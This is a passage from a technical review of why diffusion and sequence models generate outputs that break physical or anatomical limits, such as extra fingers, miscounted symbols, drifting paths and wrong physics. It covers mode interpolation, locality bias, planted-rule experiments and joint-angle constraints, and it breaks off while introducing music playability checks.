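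A generated hand can be faulty even with the right number of fingers. *RODS* (2025), a paper on a modified sampling method, shows hands with deformed palms and hands with five fingers in an impossible arrangement. Interpolation doesn't always produce a fault, though. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier work that deliberately steers diffusion models to blend attributes in ways absent from the training data. Such a blend can be both novel and feasible.

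Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, consider mode interpolation a partial explanation and add another. They estimate how many independent directions a generated picture can vary in while remaining something the model could produce. For a real hand, these include the spread of the fingers and the colour of the skin. Among 128 human-labelled generated hands, the faulty ones tended to have more such directions, and this number separated them from the correct ones better than the fluctuation did. They conclude that the model adds directions that don't exist in reality, such as a variable number of fingers. This conclusion describes where the faults occur but doesn't explain why training produces the extra directions.

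### Locality

Making a network match the exact formula would not solve the problem, because the sampler would then reproduce training images. For a finite training set, the formula predicts the clean sample as a weighted average of the training images, and as the noise falls, nearly all the weight shifts to one image. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) point out that anything original in a diffusion model's output must therefore come from a failure to learn the formula. They study which failures produce sensible new images.

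Convolutional networks compute each output pixel from a window of nearby pixels and repeat the same computation across the image. The best estimate of the clean image under these two restrictions has an exact formula. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch of the same size in the training images, then averages the centre pixels of those patches, giving more weight to closer matches. As the noise falls, the estimate for each pixel comes to depend on one training patch, but pixels far apart can depend on patches from different images.

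Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted formula can produce only these two. With a three-by-three-pixel window, the restricted formula produces a huge number of black-and-white mosaics, in which each pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels in its window. Every small patch resembles one training image more than the other, but the whole picture resembles neither.

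Kamb and Ganguli tested the restricted formula against trained networks on four sets of small images. They measured how large a window the networks effectively used at each noise level and put those sizes into the formula. The window was large early in sampling and shrank to less than about five pixels toward the end. Given the same starting noise, the formula and the network produced nearly the same picture. The median $r^2$, the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula accounts for, was about 0.9 or higher.

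Some infeasible outputs arise because the network computes each pixel from only a small window around it. Networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and a formula restricted to the same kind of window often produced the same garment from the same noise. At the hem of a pair of trousers, a few grey pixels may match training patches that show a leg, so they become a leg, even if the garment already has two legs outside the window. Limits on counts, or on several values combined, are prone to this error because each part can be correct while the total is wrong.

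This is unusually strong evidence because the local formula predicts individual faults without any training. However, it applies fully only to networks made of convolutions, and larger image generators usually also use *attention*, which lets every part of an image directly influence every other part. On one network with attention, the local formula's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that can only reproduce training images. The network often produced a recognisable object where the local formula gave a jumble of patches. Attention therefore corrects part of the problem, but Kamb and Ganguli have no theory of how much.

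The timing of errors also varies between experiments. Kamb and Ganguli trace the extra limbs to the last part of sampling. In Aithal and colleagues' shapes model, sampling counts down from step 1,000, and the picture, including the number of squares, had usually settled by about step 700. *RODS* reports that generated faces often start to go wrong midway through sampling. The models add noise on different schedules, so their step numbers aren't directly comparable, but locality late in sampling is unlikely to explain every counting error.

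### Local generation bias

In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can use the whole image avoids the errors caused by small windows. They used pictures of symbols that obey a rule. In one set, each picture contained four handwritten digits in a square, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations of digits, 670 obey this rule. They trained on 470 of these and held back 200.

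One network was a U-Net, a convolutional network with added attention, and the other was a diffusion transformer, which relies on attention throughout. Both soon learned to draw clear digits, but most of the sums were still wrong. By the end of training, 20.6 percent of the U-Net's pictures had correct sums, compared with 6.7 percent for digits chosen at random. The transformer reached about 90 percent, but by reproducing combinations from its training set. For both networks, fewer than 0.5 percent of the pictures showed a correct combination that was not in the training data.

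To measure how far a network works locally, Lu and colleagues define the *Local Dependency Ratio*. Take a region $R$ of the image, such as the quarter that contains the first digit. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's output in $R$ with respect to every input pixel, and let $J_R$ be the part of $J$ for input pixels inside $R$. Then

$$\text{LDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert J_R \rVert^2}{\lVert J \rVert^2}\right],$$

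where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A ratio of 1 means that the output in the region depends on nothing outside it. If a network were equally sensitive to all pixels, the ratio for a quarter of the image would be 0.25.

The U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training, even though its attention layers gave it access to the other digits. The transformer's ratio also started high, then fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps as the share of correct sums rose quickly. The networks could therefore use the whole image, but training led them to a local solution first.

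The proposed reason is that pairs of symbols carry little information about the rule. Suppose three symbols, each +1 or −1, must have a product of +1. The valid sequences are (+,+,+), (+,−,−), (−,+,−) and (−,−,+). Any two of the symbols take all four combinations of signs equally often, so knowing one symbol doesn't help predict another, and the rule can be detected only by looking at all three. A network can reduce its loss quickly by learning what each symbol looks like and how often it appears, but not by comparing two symbols.

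For data of this kind, Lu and colleagues prove that if each output of a simple two-layer network depends only on its own input, gradient training never changes that. They also prove that early training brings a sufficiently wide network close to this state when its starting weights are small. Such a network generates each symbol independently, so half of its sequences break the product rule. In their experiment with 16 parentheses, where the number of left parentheses had to be even, about half of the generated pictures were wrong until the end of training.

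Lu and colleagues also describe the digits as pairwise independent, but this is only approximately true. If it were exact, two zeros would appear in the top row of four or five of the 670 valid combinations, but they appear in only one. The fingers of a hand are much further from independent, because the position of one finger helps a lot in predicting the position of the next, so the theorem doesn't cover hands. The same bias may still affect them, since Lu and colleagues found similar behaviour early in training on real English words and Chinese characters. They also measured high ratios in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 when these models generated images containing text.

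### Small errors along a sequence

The errors so far are visible in a single picture, but models of motion can also make errors that show up only across many outputs. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on paths through a maze, chosen so that their lengths were spread evenly between 3.80 and 4.65 units. The model learned to get through the maze, and each path looked plausible, but the paths were too long on average.

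Geometry explains why the errors make paths longer. A path in this experiment has 127 steps, and a typical step is 0.034 units long, for a total of about 4.32. If every point moves sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.005, each step becomes about 2 percent longer on average, and the whole path grows to about 4.41. The errors don't cancel, because a sideways error in either direction lengthens the path. Each shift adds little to the training loss.

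An uneven mix of path lengths doesn't have to break any limit, since a long path may be feasible. But if a battery allowed a robot to travel only 4.65 units, the same unevenness would push many of the longest paths over the limit, even though each step would still look normal. Limits over time and exact relations are the easiest to break, because they depend on a total or on many quantities at once.

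Nishi and colleagues used this reasoning to make a prediction. They took each real trajectory, replaced short pieces with similar pieces from other trajectories, added some noise, and measured the physical quantity again. This imitates a diffusion model's errors without running one, although they matched the overall size of the errors to the trained model's.

They tested it on artificial sequences, such as the *tent map*, in which each number follows from the last by $x_{t+1} = r\min(x_t, 1 - x_t)$. Each step multiplies a small error by $r$. At $r = 1.9$, an error of one millionth grows to about 0.4 in 20 steps. The training sequences used values of $r$ spread evenly from 0 to 2. In the model's output, values of $r$ between about 1.1 and 1.4 were too common and those above about 1.5 were too rare. Matching the training distribution would require moving 18.6 percent of the probability. The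 prediction differed from the model's actual distribution by only 3.6 percent on the same measure. For smooth sine waves, where errors don't grow along the sequence, the model's mix was off by only 2.6 percent.

The fault persisted after changes to the network. Longer training still left 17.8 percent of the probability misplaced, and a larger convolutional window left 19.4 percent. A network that processed the whole sequence at once misplaced 44.9 percent, so this kind of error doesn't require a network with a local design.

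A transformer that generated the sequence one number at a time misplaced 36.8 percent. Nishi and colleagues' prediction method covers only diffusion models, so it doesn't explain this result. Next-token models have a known weakness called *exposure bias*. During training, such a model always continues a real sequence, but during generation it continues its own output, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that the training data never contained. A next-token model picks each token from a fixed list, so it can't blend two notes the way a diffusion model can blend two clusters, but it can still break joint limits.

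Speech synthesis shows a similar drift. Nishi and colleagues compared 777 sentences read by a person with the same sentences produced by a speech generator. The generated speech was slightly faster, at 4.36 syllables per second against 4.22. The generator's training loss also penalized fast speech less than slow speech, so for the same loss a recording could speed up by about 16 times as much as it could slow down. Nishi and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the generator has two separately trained stages and they did not model how the errors of one affect the other.

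### More sampling steps and the same miscounts

In toy data, Aithal and colleagues found fewer samples between clusters when they used more sampling steps. Fu and colleagues tested whether more steps also help with hands. They trained models on photographs of hands, rendered tabletops, and simple pictures with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. For each dataset, they varied the number of steps and the sampling method.

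The table gives their results for a standard deterministic sampler at 25, 50 and 100 steps, and for the original random sampler at 1,000 steps. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of miscounts among hands clear enough to count.

| Steps | Shapes: wrong count (%) | Tabletop: wrong count (%) | Hands: wrong count (%) | Hands: too malformed to count (%) | Wrong count among countable hands (%) |
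|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.47 | 9.95 | 12.95 | 18.06 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 2.79 | 9.27 | 13.85 | 12.51 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 2.32 | 8.90 | 14.55 | 10.63 | 16.3 |
| 1,000, random | 0.64 | 4.99 | 10.75 | 2.39 | 11.0 |

As the number of steps increased from 25 to 100, errors fell for the shapes and tabletops but rose for hands. Fu and colleagues propose that extra steps amplify local inconsistencies in complex images. The last column suggests a simpler reason for most of the rise. With more steps, fewer hands were too malformed to count, and some of the newly countable hands had the wrong number of fingers. Among countable hands, the error rate barely changed.

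That fits the earlier control, in which the exact formula produced no stray samples. More steps make a deterministic sampler follow the network's estimate more closely, which doesn't help if the estimate itself leads to a sixth finger. Smoothing, locality and invented directions of variation are all faults in the estimate, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. It does count against treating the toy clusters as a complete model of hands, since extra steps helped with the clusters but not with hands.

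The random sampler did better on all three sets, but it takes ten times as many steps as the longest deterministic run and adds fresh noise after each step. Fu and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Even with this sampler, about one countable hand in nine had the wrong number of fingers, while the error rate for shapes fell below 1 percent.

These rates probably understate the faults. The program that counts fingertips accepts a hand with two thumbs and three fingers, or one with five middle fingers, because the total is five. Fu and colleagues generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large text-to-image model, and counted only those with six or more fingers as errors, because a finger may be hidden in a real photograph. The sampling method and the number of steps affected this model's errors in much the same way as those of the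 model trained only on hands.

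## Experiments that hide a known rule in the training data

Nobody has a complete list of the rules that real hands obey, so some researchers make their own data. They write a program that produces images or sequences under a rule they choose, the *planted rule*, and train a generator on the results without giving it the rule. Then they measure the relevant features of the generator's outputs and count how many outputs break the rule. The rendered tabletops and four-digit sums described earlier were data of this kind.

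The program that measures generated samples makes errors too, so researchers first run it on data that obey the rule. For example, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, wrote a program that measures a ball's speed in a video. Its average error on videos from their simulator was 0.010, so even a perfect generator would score about the same.

### Counts and positions

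Deshpande, Anastasio and Brooks (2021), in *A Method for Evaluating Deep Generative Models of Images*, wrote three such programs, which they call *stochastic context models*. Each draws random images but keeps certain relations between the parts fixed. They were motivated by medical imaging, where a picture can look natural and still show organs in the wrong number or place. They tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a network that makes images trains against another that tries to tell them from real ones. Deshpande, Özbey and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the capacity of a denoising diffusion probabilistic model*, then used the same three designs to compare a diffusion model with a GAN called StyleGAN2.

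In one design, every image is a grid of 64 letters with exactly 24 H's, 16 L's, 8 X's, 8 Y's, 4 Z's, 2 K's, 1 V and 1 W. A Y stands to the right of every X, and a Z stands directly above every K, V and W. Otherwise the letters can go anywhere.

Deshpande and colleagues trained both models on 131,072 of these grids, then took 10,000 fully legible images from each. All eight letter counts were right in 9,852 of the diffusion model's images but in only 8 of StyleGAN2's. A program that drew each letter independently, with the right average frequencies, would get all eight counts right about once in 44,000 images. The diffusion model must therefore have coordinated letters across the whole grid, so it can learn some counts despite the locality that produces three-legged trousers.

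A looser check, the chi-squared test, would have hidden the difference. About 99 percent of the images from both models passed this standard test of whether counts fit given proportions. It allows for as much variation as random drawing would produce, so it accepts many images with wrong counts.

Another design divides the image into 256 tiles, 80 bright and 176 dark. The bright tiles form one of eight fixed patterns, and 24 positions are dark in all eight. Both models reproduced one of the patterns in at least about 98 percent of their images. The diffusion model put a bright tile in one of the 24 always-dark positions in 0.1 percent of its images. StyleGAN2 never did, and neither did the GANs that Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2021.

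The diffusion model was far better than StyleGAN2 at getting letter counts right, but slightly worse at keeping out of forbidden places. Deshpande and colleagues infer that it learned the small pieces of the patterns but not the whole patterns. Its errors fit this account, because they were mostly well-formed pieces in the wrong place, while StyleGAN2's errors were blends of several pieces.

The remaining design is a Voronoi diagram. The program scatters points over the image and assigns each pixel to its nearest point, which forms one region per point. Every training image has 16, 32, 48 or 64 regions. Both models generated many images with region counts in between, and the diffusion model also generated some with about 80.

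An image with 40 regions breaks the planted rule, but it can still be a genuine Voronoi diagram. To check this, Deshpande and colleagues measured other properties, such as the number of junctions between regions and the spread of region sizes. In the diffusion model's images, these properties changed with the number of regions as they do in the training data, but in StyleGAN2's images they often didn't. The diffusion model broke the rule that the programmers chose, but it seems to have mostly kept the one that comes from geometry.

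### Exact quantities

The Voronoi images also follow a shading rule in which larger regions are a brighter grey. In every training image, the rank correlation between region size and brightness is exactly 1. The correlation fell below 0.9 in about 13 percent of the images generated by StyleGAN2 and 4 percent of those generated by the diffusion model.

In the tile design, the program draws the pixels of bright tiles from one fixed distribution of grey levels and the pixels of dark tiles from another. Deshpande and colleagues tested every generated image against both distributions. None of the diffusion model's images passed for either kind of tile. None of StyleGAN2's images passed for the bright tiles, and 9 percent passed for the dark ones.

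In 2021, Deshpande and colleagues found a similar failure in GANs. It showed up only when they checked individual images, because the grey levels pooled over all images looked right. But the test is strict. An image has more than 20,000 pixels in bright tiles, and with that many, even a slight departure from the distribution counts as a failure. The models did not reproduce the distributions exactly, but a person may not see the difference in the images.

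Han and colleagues separated coarse rules from exact ones more directly. They designed four kinds of simple picture, including the sun, pole and shadow described earlier, each with a coarse rule and an exact rule. They trained a diffusion model on 2,000 to 4,000 small pictures of each kind and generated 2,000 new ones. A program found each part by its colour, set aside pictures with a part missing, and measured the rest.

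| Picture | Coarse rule | Exact rule | Set aside (%) | Broke the coarse rule | Fit to the exact rule ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides of the pole | $l_1h_2 = l_2h_1$ | 30 | 1 picture | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles in perspective | Nearer rectangle longer | Lengths in exact proportion to position | 40 | None | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | Different radii | One radius $\sqrt{2}$ times the other | 42 | None | 0.57 |
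| Two squares | Upper square smaller | Lower side 1.5 times the upper | 25 | None | 0.79 |

$R^2$ was close to 1 for the training pictures, so errors in the measuring program don't explain the lower values. The coarse rules are easier to follow because a small error in a shadow's length can't move the shadow to the other side of the pole. A model could break that rule only by drawing an arrangement unlike anything in its training data.

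The coarse results look better than they are because they exclude the pictures that the program set aside. Every training picture contains all its parts, so a picture without a sun is also outside the feasible set. By that standard, between a quarter and two fifths of the outputs broke a count rule, although the program may have rejected some of them only because a colour was slightly off.

The two sides of the exact equation were within 1 percent of each other in only 10 of the sun pictures. That number is hard to interpret because the pictures are 32 pixels wide, so a single pixel is 3 percent of the width. Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate pictures that obey the exact rule from pictures that obey only the coarse one. It was right 60 to 80 percent of the time, so the exact rule is hard to detect in the pixels, even for a network trained to look for it.

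### The constant-error theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that a simple diffusion model can't learn a particular exact rule. Each image consists of several patches. One patch is $\zeta\mathbf{u}$ and another is $(1-\zeta)\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are fixed perpendicular patterns of length 1 and $\zeta$ is a random strength between two positive bounds. The planted rule is that the two strengths add up to 1. The other patches are independent of these two.

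Let $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ be the weights of the image and the noise in the noisy image $x_t$. For the two patches, the ideal score is

$$-\frac{x_t}{\beta_t^2} + \frac{\alpha_t}{\beta_t^2}\begin{bmatrix} a\,\mathbf{u} \\ b\,\mathbf{v} \end{bmatrix},$$

where $a$ is the average of $\zeta$ given the noisy image and $b$ is the average of $1-\zeta$. Since the strengths add up to 1 in every image, $a + b = 1$ at every noise level. The coefficients of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ in a network that obeys the rule must therefore always add up to $\alpha_t/\beta_t^2$. If $\psi_t(x_t)$ is the sum that a trained network actually gives, its *rule-conforming error* is

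$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\psi_t(x_t) - \frac{\alpha_t}{\beta_t^2}\right)^2\right].$$

The theorem concerns a two-layer network with a polynomial activation function and a separate group of $m$ neurons for each patch. $\mathcal{E}$ is at least as large as a certain variance wherever gradient descent converges. That variance is positive if a polynomial determined by the trained weights isn't constant and each patch has sufficiently more than $m$ dimensions. In the simplest case, with one linear neuron per patch, small random starting weights and a moderate noise level, the error is the sum of two positive constants. More training examples wouldn't remove this error, because the proof already uses the average loss over the whole data distribution.

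Much of this result follows from the design of the network. Each neuron receives only one patch, so $\psi_t$ has the form $f(x^{(1)}) + g(x^{(2)})$. The noise in the two patches is independent, so the sum can stay constant only if $f$ and $g$ are both constant, and then the network ignores its input. Lu and colleagues' result about simple networks that treat each symbol separately follows for a similar reason.

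The theorem shows only that a network without access to both quantities can't learn a relation between them. It doesn't cover larger image generators, whose networks can compare one part of an image with another. The ideal score minimises the training objective and obeys the rule exactly, which contradicts Han and colleagues' conclusion that the objective is incompatible with learning exact rules. The theorem also doesn't explain the low $R^2$ values in the experiments, which used a more capable network. The smoothing and local bias described in the previous section may explain them.

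### Simulated anatomy

The 2023 comparison also included a more realistic data set. Deshpande and colleagues took 108,000 cross-sections of breasts from VICTRE, a program that simulates breast anatomy for trials of imaging equipment. They adapted the images to show only skin, fat, glandular tissue and ligaments.

People without medical training examined 200 training images and 200 images from the diffusion model. Ligaments had major breaks in about 1 in 6 of the training images and 1 in 3 of the generated ones. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model's error is that it produces these breaks too often. Unbroken ligaments aren't a feasibility constraint here, because some training images have breaks too, so a single broken ligament doesn't prove that an image is infeasible.

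The diffusion model also generated some breasts made almost entirely of glandular tissue, a proportion that no training image had. StyleGAN2 reproduced the proportions of fat and glandular tissue better, but was worse at the shapes of the tissues and the structure of the ligaments.

Other models make similar errors on these images. *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in which 12 participants trained generators on the same images. The winner used a diffusion model and the joint runners-up used GANs, yet the submitted models had similar faults.

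### Speeds that the data leave out

Training data usually covers only part of what is physically possible. A ball can roll at speeds that no training video shows, and a model that had learned the law of motion would predict its movement correctly at those speeds too. Kang and colleagues tested whether a diffusion model could do this, using simulated videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest.

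The best model was almost perfect inside the training range. For the ball moving at constant speed, its average error was 0.012, barely above the measuring program's own error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

When the model made errors, it copied the nearest training case. In one experiment, the training videos contained only speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. When the first frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the generated ball's speed drifted toward the slow or the fast range, which breaks the law of inertia. This is the opposite of mode interpolation, in which a model fills the gap between groups of training data. When the gap was narrower, the model got most of the missing speeds right.

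In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model on videos of fast balls moving in both directions and then showed it slow ones. In some of the videos it generated, the slow ball suddenly turned around, apparently because the closest match in the training data was a fast ball going the other way.

The model also consistently relied on some features more than others when matching a new case to its training examples. After training on red balls and blue squares, it turned a red square into a ball right after the given frames. Kang and colleagues ran 1,400 tests that set colour against shape, and the model kept the colour and changed the shape in all of them. Further comparisons ranked the features, from most to least influential, as colour, size, speed and shape. A model that gives up shape first is poorly suited to keeping limits on bodies and objects, since many of those limits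 are about shape.

Even in ordinary scenes, the model sometimes wrongly predicted whether a ball would fit through a gap when their widths differed by only a pixel. The resulting videos looked plausible, but the simulator would have produced a different outcome.

### Orbits and the law behind them

A model can also predict well inside its training range without learning the law that produced the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' positions, which it did with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

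They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. They trained the model further on a small number of known forces and looked at the forces it predicted elsewhere. If the model already computed something like the force in order to predict orbits, a few examples should be enough for it to output the force correctly.

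The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits given numbers, on its predictions for five groups of solar systems. The search found a different formula for each group, and one of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't include distance. The search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

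Later work suggests that this test damaged the model. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size, but left the model unchanged and fitted a linear formula to its internal activations. In 50 tests outside the training range, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of formula applied to the raw positions. After the further training that Vafa and colleagues had used, the correlation was 0.05.

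Internò and colleagues trace the loss to the extra training data, in which every star had the same mass. Training on such narrow data weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance. But even the formula for the unchanged model was wrong by about a quarter on average. Vafa and colleagues also anticipated this kind of objection, and replied that reading a quantity out of a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

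The format of the training data was another obstacle. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Tokens for neighbouring positions start training with unrelated internal representations, so the model has to learn from data which positions are close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned this only roughly. The paper reports that the model encoded a circular orbit as four blurred clouds.

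They trained new models that received positions as plain numbers, with some noise added to the past positions so that the models would learn to correct small errors. What these models learned depended on how much of the past they could use. With 100 past positions, the activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was almost perfect (about 0.999) and the ellipse less so. Two positions are enough because, for short time steps, Newton's law gives approximately

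$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The models with a long memory predicted orbits more accurately, so learning the force better didn't lead to better predictions. This experiment was also easier than the original because the sun's mass $M$ was the same throughout. If $M$ varies, two positions are not enough to determine the next one.

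A model may not need to learn the law to produce feasible outputs. Vafa and colleagues also trained several kinds of network on a token that moves along a line of five positions and can't go past either end. The networks' top predicted move was always legal. On 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which the position of the pieces decides which moves are legal, the top prediction was legal about 90 percent of the time.

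When the Othello models were then trained to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right legal moves. Apparently they had kept the information that determines which moves are legal and lost some of the rest. Such a model can stay within a limit in familiar situations without representing the process behind it, but it may fail on a different task.

### What more data and larger models changed

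More data and larger models reduced error inside the training range but hardly at all outside it. In the constant-speed test, Kang and colleagues lowered the error inside the range from 0.022 to 0.012 by going from 30,000 videos and 22 million parameters to 3 million videos and 310 million parameters. Outside the range, a medium-sized model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as the data grew tenfold at each step, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that an evaluation by Huberman and colleagues the same year also found that larger video models failed to extrapolate basic mechanics and copied the nearest familiar example.

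Training on more combinations of objects greatly improved the model's videos of unseen combinations. Kang and colleagues built each scene from a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations, and kept 10 for testing. With 6 combinations in the training data, people judged 67 percent of the videos of unseen combinations physically implausible. The figure fell to 18 percent with 30 combinations and 10 percent with 60. For combinations the model had seen, it stayed at 2 or 3 percent.

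The number of videos grew with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. But the steady results on familiar combinations suggest that the variety of combinations mattered more than the number of videos. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations still failed on 24 percent of the unseen ones.

Han and colleagues repeated their tasks with up to 40,000 pictures, images twice as wide, and transformer networks, and the models still followed the coarse rules but missed the exact ones. The much larger models FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8 billion, drew buildings with shadows in the wrong direction and toys with mismatched reflections. These examples don't measure how often such errors occur, but they show that the fault isn't limited to small models.

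The way data enter a model can matter more than size. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues measured how well a transformer's codes for positions came to reflect the true positions, using simple waves in place of orbits. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the shortfall was approximately

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Keeping the same quality with ten times as many bins takes about 14 times as much data. Lengthening the codes beyond about eight numbers didn't help.

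Finger counts and letter counts are the same kind of rule, yet only 1.5 percent of the letter grids were wrong, compared with 11 to 16 percent of the countable hands in the previous section. The letter model had 26 times as many training images, and its letters were rigid shapes in fixed places, while fingers bend and overlap. Nobody has varied these two factors separately, so it is unknown how much adding photographs alone would help.

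Even a model whose outputs break a law may encode something about it. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture regularities associated with physics but don't enforce its laws. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* found that the internal states of such generators clearly signal whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the generated video violates the same law.

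## Writing down the limits of bodies and instruments

The researchers who planted rules in artificial data knew them exactly because they had written them. For a real hand or a real guitar, somebody has to work out the rules from knowledge of the process and write them as a test that a program can run. The test takes an output, such as a list of notes with their times, and returns yes or no, or a number for how far the output exceeds the limit. Infeasible outputs pass if the rule is too loose, while a rule that is too tight rejects things that real bodies can do.

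### Fingers, bones and joints

The simplest rule about hands is that each has five fingers, including the thumb. A photograph may hide some of them, so a count below five breaks the rule only if the whole hand is in view. A program that checks this rule also has to work out which hand each finger belongs to, since two clasped hands can show ten.

Some real hands break the rule. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiology of congenital polydactyly and syndactyly in Hunan Province, China*, examined the records of 847,755 births. Extra fingers occurred in 1.88 of every 1,000 births and joined fingers in 0.40. A limit of five therefore rejects about one newborn in 530. The share among adults is probably lower, because surgeons remove many extra fingers in childhood, but accidents leave other adults with fewer than five. By comparison, the generator that Fu and colleagues trained on hands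 drew the wrong number of fingers on one in every six to nine countable hands. The rule is therefore a good way to detect a faulty generator, but it can't prove that any one picture is false.

Bone lengths vary between people, so a rule about them needs a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$. Spurr, Iqbal and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised 3D Hand Pose Estimation via Biomechanical Constraints*, measure a violation as

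$$I(x; a, b) = \max(a - x, 0) + \max(x - b, 0).$$

$I$ is zero when $x$ lies between the limits and otherwise equals the distance to the nearer limit. The program takes the estimated positions of 21 points on a hand, computes the lengths of the 20 bones between them, and averages $I$ over the bones. It applies the same formula to the curvature of the palm and to the angles between neighbouring palm bones.

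The limits have to come from measurements, not from neat formulas such as the old claim that neighbouring finger bones stand in the golden ratio of 1.618. Singh, Wong and Zafiropoulos (2026), in *A Retrospective Radiographic Study of Metacarpal and Phalangeal Length Proportions*, tested five such formulas on X-rays of 413 hands. Of 336 comparisons, 324 differed significantly from the predicted value. One formula makes the middle and end bones of the little finger equal in length, but the middle bone was 11 to 15 percent longer on average in every group they examined. A program that enforced this formula tightly would reject typical hands. Singh and colleagues also point out that some studies measure length from joint centre to joint centre and others from one end of the bone to the other. A program must therefore measure lengths in the same way as the study that supplied its limits.

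Even with correct measurements, someone still has to choose how wide the interval should be. In *Phalangeal bone growth and implications in Turner syndrome*, the palm bone of the ring finger was on average 0.889 times as long as that of the middle finger, with a standard deviation of 0.019. The ratios follow a normal distribution, so an interval of two standard deviations on each side, from 0.851 to 0.927, leaves out about 5 percent of healthy hands. But a hand has 19 long bones, and if a program ran 19 independent tests, about six in ten healthy hands would fail at least one. With three standard deviations, only about one in twenty would fail. The true shares are lower because the ratios within a hand are correlated.

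The two outer joints of a finger are hinges, while the knuckle also moves from side to side. *A Tangible Solution for Hand Motion Tracking in Clinical Applications* (Salchow-Hömmen, Callies and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that uses these limits to correct readings from motion sensors taped to the fingers. The program removes any rotation that a joint can't make, such as a sideways bend at a hinge, then restricts the end joint to between −20° and 100° and the middle joint to between −20° and 120°, where 0° is straight and negative angles are backward bends. These ranges include a tolerance on top of the published limits.

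Published limits differ, especially for the end joint of the finger. A hand-surgery standard quoted in *An Intelligent Hand-Assisted Diagnosis System Based on Information Fusion* gives that joint a normal range of 30° to 45°. *Continuous and simultaneous estimation of finger kinematics* lists a theoretical limit of 80°. Participants in that study bent the end joint of the index finger to 46° on average (standard deviation 22°), so a 45° limit would probably rule out positions that about half of them reached.

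The limit also depends on what moves the joint. According to *The Latest Research Progress on Bionic Artificial Hands*, people can bend their knuckles backwards by 30° to 40° using their own muscles, but in some people an outside force can bend them by up to 90°. A finger can't be bent back by 70° when the hand is raised in the air, but some people could bend one that far by leaning on a table.

Separate limits on each angle are still too loose, because the angles depend on one another. A straight finger moves easily from side to side at the knuckle, but a finger bent to a right angle there hardly does. A program that checks bending and sideways movement separately accepts a fully bent finger that is also fully spread, which is the same fault as fitting a rectangle to a triangle in the earlier example. Spurr and colleagues instead plot the two angles of each joint against each other for many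 real poses, draw a ten-cornered outline around the points, and allow only the combinations inside it.

An outline drawn from recorded poses is only as wide as the range of poses recorded. In one data set, people gripped objects and turned them in front of a camera, so their fingers hardly moved and the resulting outlines were very tight. A hand-tracking network trained with these outlines had an average error of 18.50 mm, slightly worse than the 18.30 mm it reached with separate limits. Both errors were much lower than the 23.71 mm of a network trained without anatomical rules.

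### Simple checks for written music

Rules for instruments are easier to apply than rules for hands in photographs, because a musical score already lists the notes. The playability checks in *Text2Score* need only the pitches, the times and the name of the instrument. The table explains each check and gives the results for three systems that write music from text descriptions. ComposerX is a group of language-model agents, and MIDI-LLM is a language model that writes MIDI directly.

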